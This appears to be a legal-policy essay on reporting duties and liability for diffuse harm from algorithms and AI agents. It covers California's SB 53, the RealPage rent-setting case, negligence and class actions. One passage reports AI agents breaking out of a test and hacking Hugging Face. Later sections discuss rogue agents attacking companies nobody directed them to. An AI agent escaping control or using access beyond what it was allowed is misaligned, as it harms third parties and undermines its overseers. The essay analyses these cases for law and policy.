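The closest legal term for diffuse harm is the EU's "widespread infringement", which means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report widespread infringements as well as serious incidents.

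American consumer law also covers small losses to many people, as the FTC recognised in 1980. New York broadened its own law on February 17, 2026, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026). Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* explains that individuals can sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can act against unfair or abusive ones. A customer who paid a false fee could therefore sue, while one who got a bad deal without being misled would have to rely on the attorney general to act.

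There are good reasons to base a reporting duty on single incidents. A developer can often tell within days that its model carried out a cyberattack, but economists may need years to show that 10 million people paid too much. If officials received a report about every overcharge, they might soon read the reports carelessly, as programmers do with approval requests. Consumer law already deals with false fees, but few older laws were written to cover AI models that help build weapons. Lawsuits also work poorly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage.

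Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes another purpose of SB 53, which is to collect reports from developers as evidence for better rules later. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. This purpose is a reason to broaden the reporting duty to cover diffuse harm, since legislators who receive reports only about disasters won't learn from them about small losses.

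The threshold can also exclude sizable incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In November 2026, state officials recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

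U.S. health-privacy rules offer a model for counting small harms without flooding officials with reports. A hospital that leaks the records of 500 or more patients has to tell the federal government within 60 days. It logs smaller leaks and submits the log once a year. A similar rule could require a company to log small losses that its agents cause, and to report promptly once losses from the same fault pass a set yearly total. Someone would still have to decide which losses share a fault, but a company with good records can do that more easily than its customers can.

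### RealPage and the rent on 4.5 million apartments

RealPage's rent-setting software shows how large a diffuse harm from an algorithm can be. Landlords gave RealPage private data, such as the rents tenants had actually agreed to and how many apartments were empty. The software combined data from competing landlords and recommended a rent for each apartment. In August 2024 the U.S. Justice Department and eight states sued, alleging that landlords who should have been competing were using RealPage to raise rents together.

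Landlords can gain by raising rents together, as in this invented example. A landlord with 100 apartments at $1,500 a month collects $150,000. If only this landlord raises the rent by $70 and six tenants move to cheaper buildings nearby, the remaining 94 pay $147,580, so the increase loses money. If the nearby buildings also raise rents by $70, perhaps only two tenants leave, and the other 98 pay $153,860.

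In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination of this kind cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Its economists used a model of how landlords choose rents to compare the rents landlords would set in competition with those they would set jointly through the software. The difference was greatest where many nearby apartments used the software. At $840 a year each, $3.8 billion corresponds to about 4.5 million apartments. The economists considered their total a likely lower bound, partly because landlords who don't use the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

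The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim had estimated a smaller increase, about $25 a month for each of some 4.2 million apartments, or $1.3 billion a year. They also found that landlords using such software cut rents faster when demand was weak.

RealPage answered that landlords can reject its recommendations and often do, that the software recommends cuts as well as increases, and that rents are high because there are too few homes. The shortage is real, but it doesn't refute the estimate, which compares rents with and without coordination under the same shortage. The point about rejected recommendations is stronger, because a model in which landlords set rents jointly will overstate the cost if they often ignore the software.

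The Justice Department and RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, to train its models only on private data at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement returns no money to tenants.

Even the lower estimate exceeds $1 billion a year. SB 53 would still not apply to a similar case today, because raising rents month by month is not a single incident and involves no weapon, cyberattack, theft or escape from control.

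### A barge, a tug and the price of care

Where no reporting rule applies, the threat of a lawsuit may still persuade a company to take care. Judge Learned Hand described how this should work in a 1947 case about the barge *Anna C*. The barge broke loose while a tug's crew was adjusting the lines at a New York pier. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time to save it.

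Hand wrote that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution when its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L*:

$$B < PL.$$

This is close to the gate rule, under which a review is worthwhile if *c* is less than *qH*. The cost of the review corresponds to *B*, and *PL* is the expected harm that a precaution would prevent if it always worked. A company that expects to pay for the harm it carelessly causes has a financial reason to do this calculation and to count outsiders' losses in it. The payment works somewhat like Pigou's tax, except that the company pays only if somebody sues and wins.

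Let *s* be the share of the harm for which the company expects to pay. If it considers only its own money, it takes the precaution when

$$B < s\,q\,H.$$

If a $10 million system of checks would certainly have prevented the false $200 fees, the company was clearly careless by Hand's test, since $10 million is far less than the $2 billion in fees. But if only one victim in a thousand recovers the $200, the company pays out $2 million and saves $8 million by skipping the checks. The checks save the company money only if more than one victim in 200 recovers the fee.

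Most victims won't sue over $200, because a lawyer would cost more. But Jake Moffatt, a Canadian, sued Air Canada when its chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. In 2024 a small claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had a cheap tribunal, a screenshot of the conversation and an obvious company to sue, while a tenant whose rent is $70 too high has no comparable evidence to show a court.

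In negligence cases, American courts also usually don't compensate a purely financial loss, one without injury or property damage, unless the parties had a special relationship. So even a third party who is willing to sue over $200 may have to rely on consumer or competition law instead.

Courts could multiply damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If one victim in a thousand sues, making the company pay a thousand times that victim's loss would restore its full incentive to prevent the harm. U.S. antitrust law triples damages, which would be enough if a third of the losses led to payment. Punitive damages can go further, but in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

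Liability for carelessness also doesn't cover harm that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. Suppose each action an agent takes earns its operator 20 cents and costs strangers 50 cents, and no precaution is worth its price. The operator isn't negligent, so it pays nothing and may run the agent a billion times. Under strict liability, where a company pays even if it was careful, the operator would lose 30 cents on every action, so it would stop.

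### One lawsuit for everybody

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Victims who could not afford separate lawsuits can together bring a $2 billion claim, which is large enough to attract good lawyers. Richard Posner, a federal judge, wrote in a 2004 case that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", and he approved of class actions for that reason.

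Tenants brought such a case against RealPage's customers. By October 2025, 26 landlords and property managers had agreed to pay more than $141 million. Divided among the 4.5 million apartments in the White House estimate, that is about $31 each before lawyers' fees, less than 4% of the estimated loss of $840 per apartment in 2023 alone. Some of the difference may reflect the risk that the tenants would have lost, and other defendants remained in the case.

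Companies can often prevent class actions by contract. In a 2011 case, customers complained about paying roughly $30 in tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court upheld a clause in their contract that required them to take disputes to private arbitration individually. The company behind an agent can put the same clause in its users' terms. Third parties generally haven't agreed to such a clause, so they can be freer to join a class action than the agent's own users.

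Members of the class must also have suffered a concrete harm. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages, because the other 6,332 had faced only a risk of harm. Under the stakes formula, a 20% chance of losing $1,000 counts as $200 of expected harm, but a federal court will usually award nothing for that chance unless the loss occurs.

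Claims are harder to combine in one case when people's losses differ. A false $200 fee suits a class action because everyone charged loses the same amount. If an agent wastes two minutes of one person's time and makes another miss a flight, the judge may decide that their claims have too little in common.

Many people never collect their share of a settlement either. A 2019 FTC study of consumer settlements that required people to submit a claim found that 9% did so in the median case, and 4% on average when cases were weighted by size. This hurts the victims, but its effect on the company's incentives depends on what happens to the unclaimed money. If the company has to pay the full amount, it has the same reason to take care. If it keeps whatever nobody claims, it may pay only a small part of what it agreed to.

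### Who pays when an agent causes the harm

All these remedies require somebody to be legally responsible. An employer generally pays for harm that employees carelessly cause at work, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so an injured outsider has to show that the user, the operator or the model's developer did something wrong.

*They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that existing law can deal with many mistakes by AI agents, but that losing control of an agent raises harder questions. If a shop tells its agent to email customers and the agent sends a false recall notice, the shop is the obvious party to sue. It is less clear whom to sue when an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to approach. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet say who is liable. This is partly because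 hacking laws usually require intent, and possibly nobody intended the attack.

This uncertainty matters more if the government relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the most important gaps concern the developers of AI models. Developers may be best placed to correct a fault that appears in a million separate sessions, and these gaps weaken their incentive to correct it.

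Doubt about who is responsible makes the problem of small claims worse. Suppose there is an even chance that a court holds anybody liable for the false fees, and that 4% of victims then collect. The expected payment is

$$0.5 \times 0.04 \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$40\text{ million}.$$

That is still enough to justify the $10 million system of checks. But a company that considered only its own costs would reject a $100 million system that prevented the same losses, even though the system would save the public 20 times its cost.

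A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for damage caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so people who each paid a false $200 fee would have to rely on other laws.

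In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) look for an incentive that works before anyone has to sue. They model a user who lets an agent operate an account on a platform such as an online shop. If the platform can refuse any agent, it can protect other people, but it can also shut out agents that threaten its profits, and developers will invest less in making agents useful. If users can bring any agent they like, developers will spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm.

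Their compromise is to protect access only for agents that pass a certification test, for example by keeping auditable records and limiting how often they act. A developer then has a reason to invest in safety even if no victim sues, because an agent that fails the test can lose access to its customers' accounts. The simulations favour this arrangement, but Zhang and Xu chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real disputes. The result also depends on what the test covers. An agent could stay within its rate limit and record every action while adding $200 to each of 10 million bills, unless the certifier also checked the charges.
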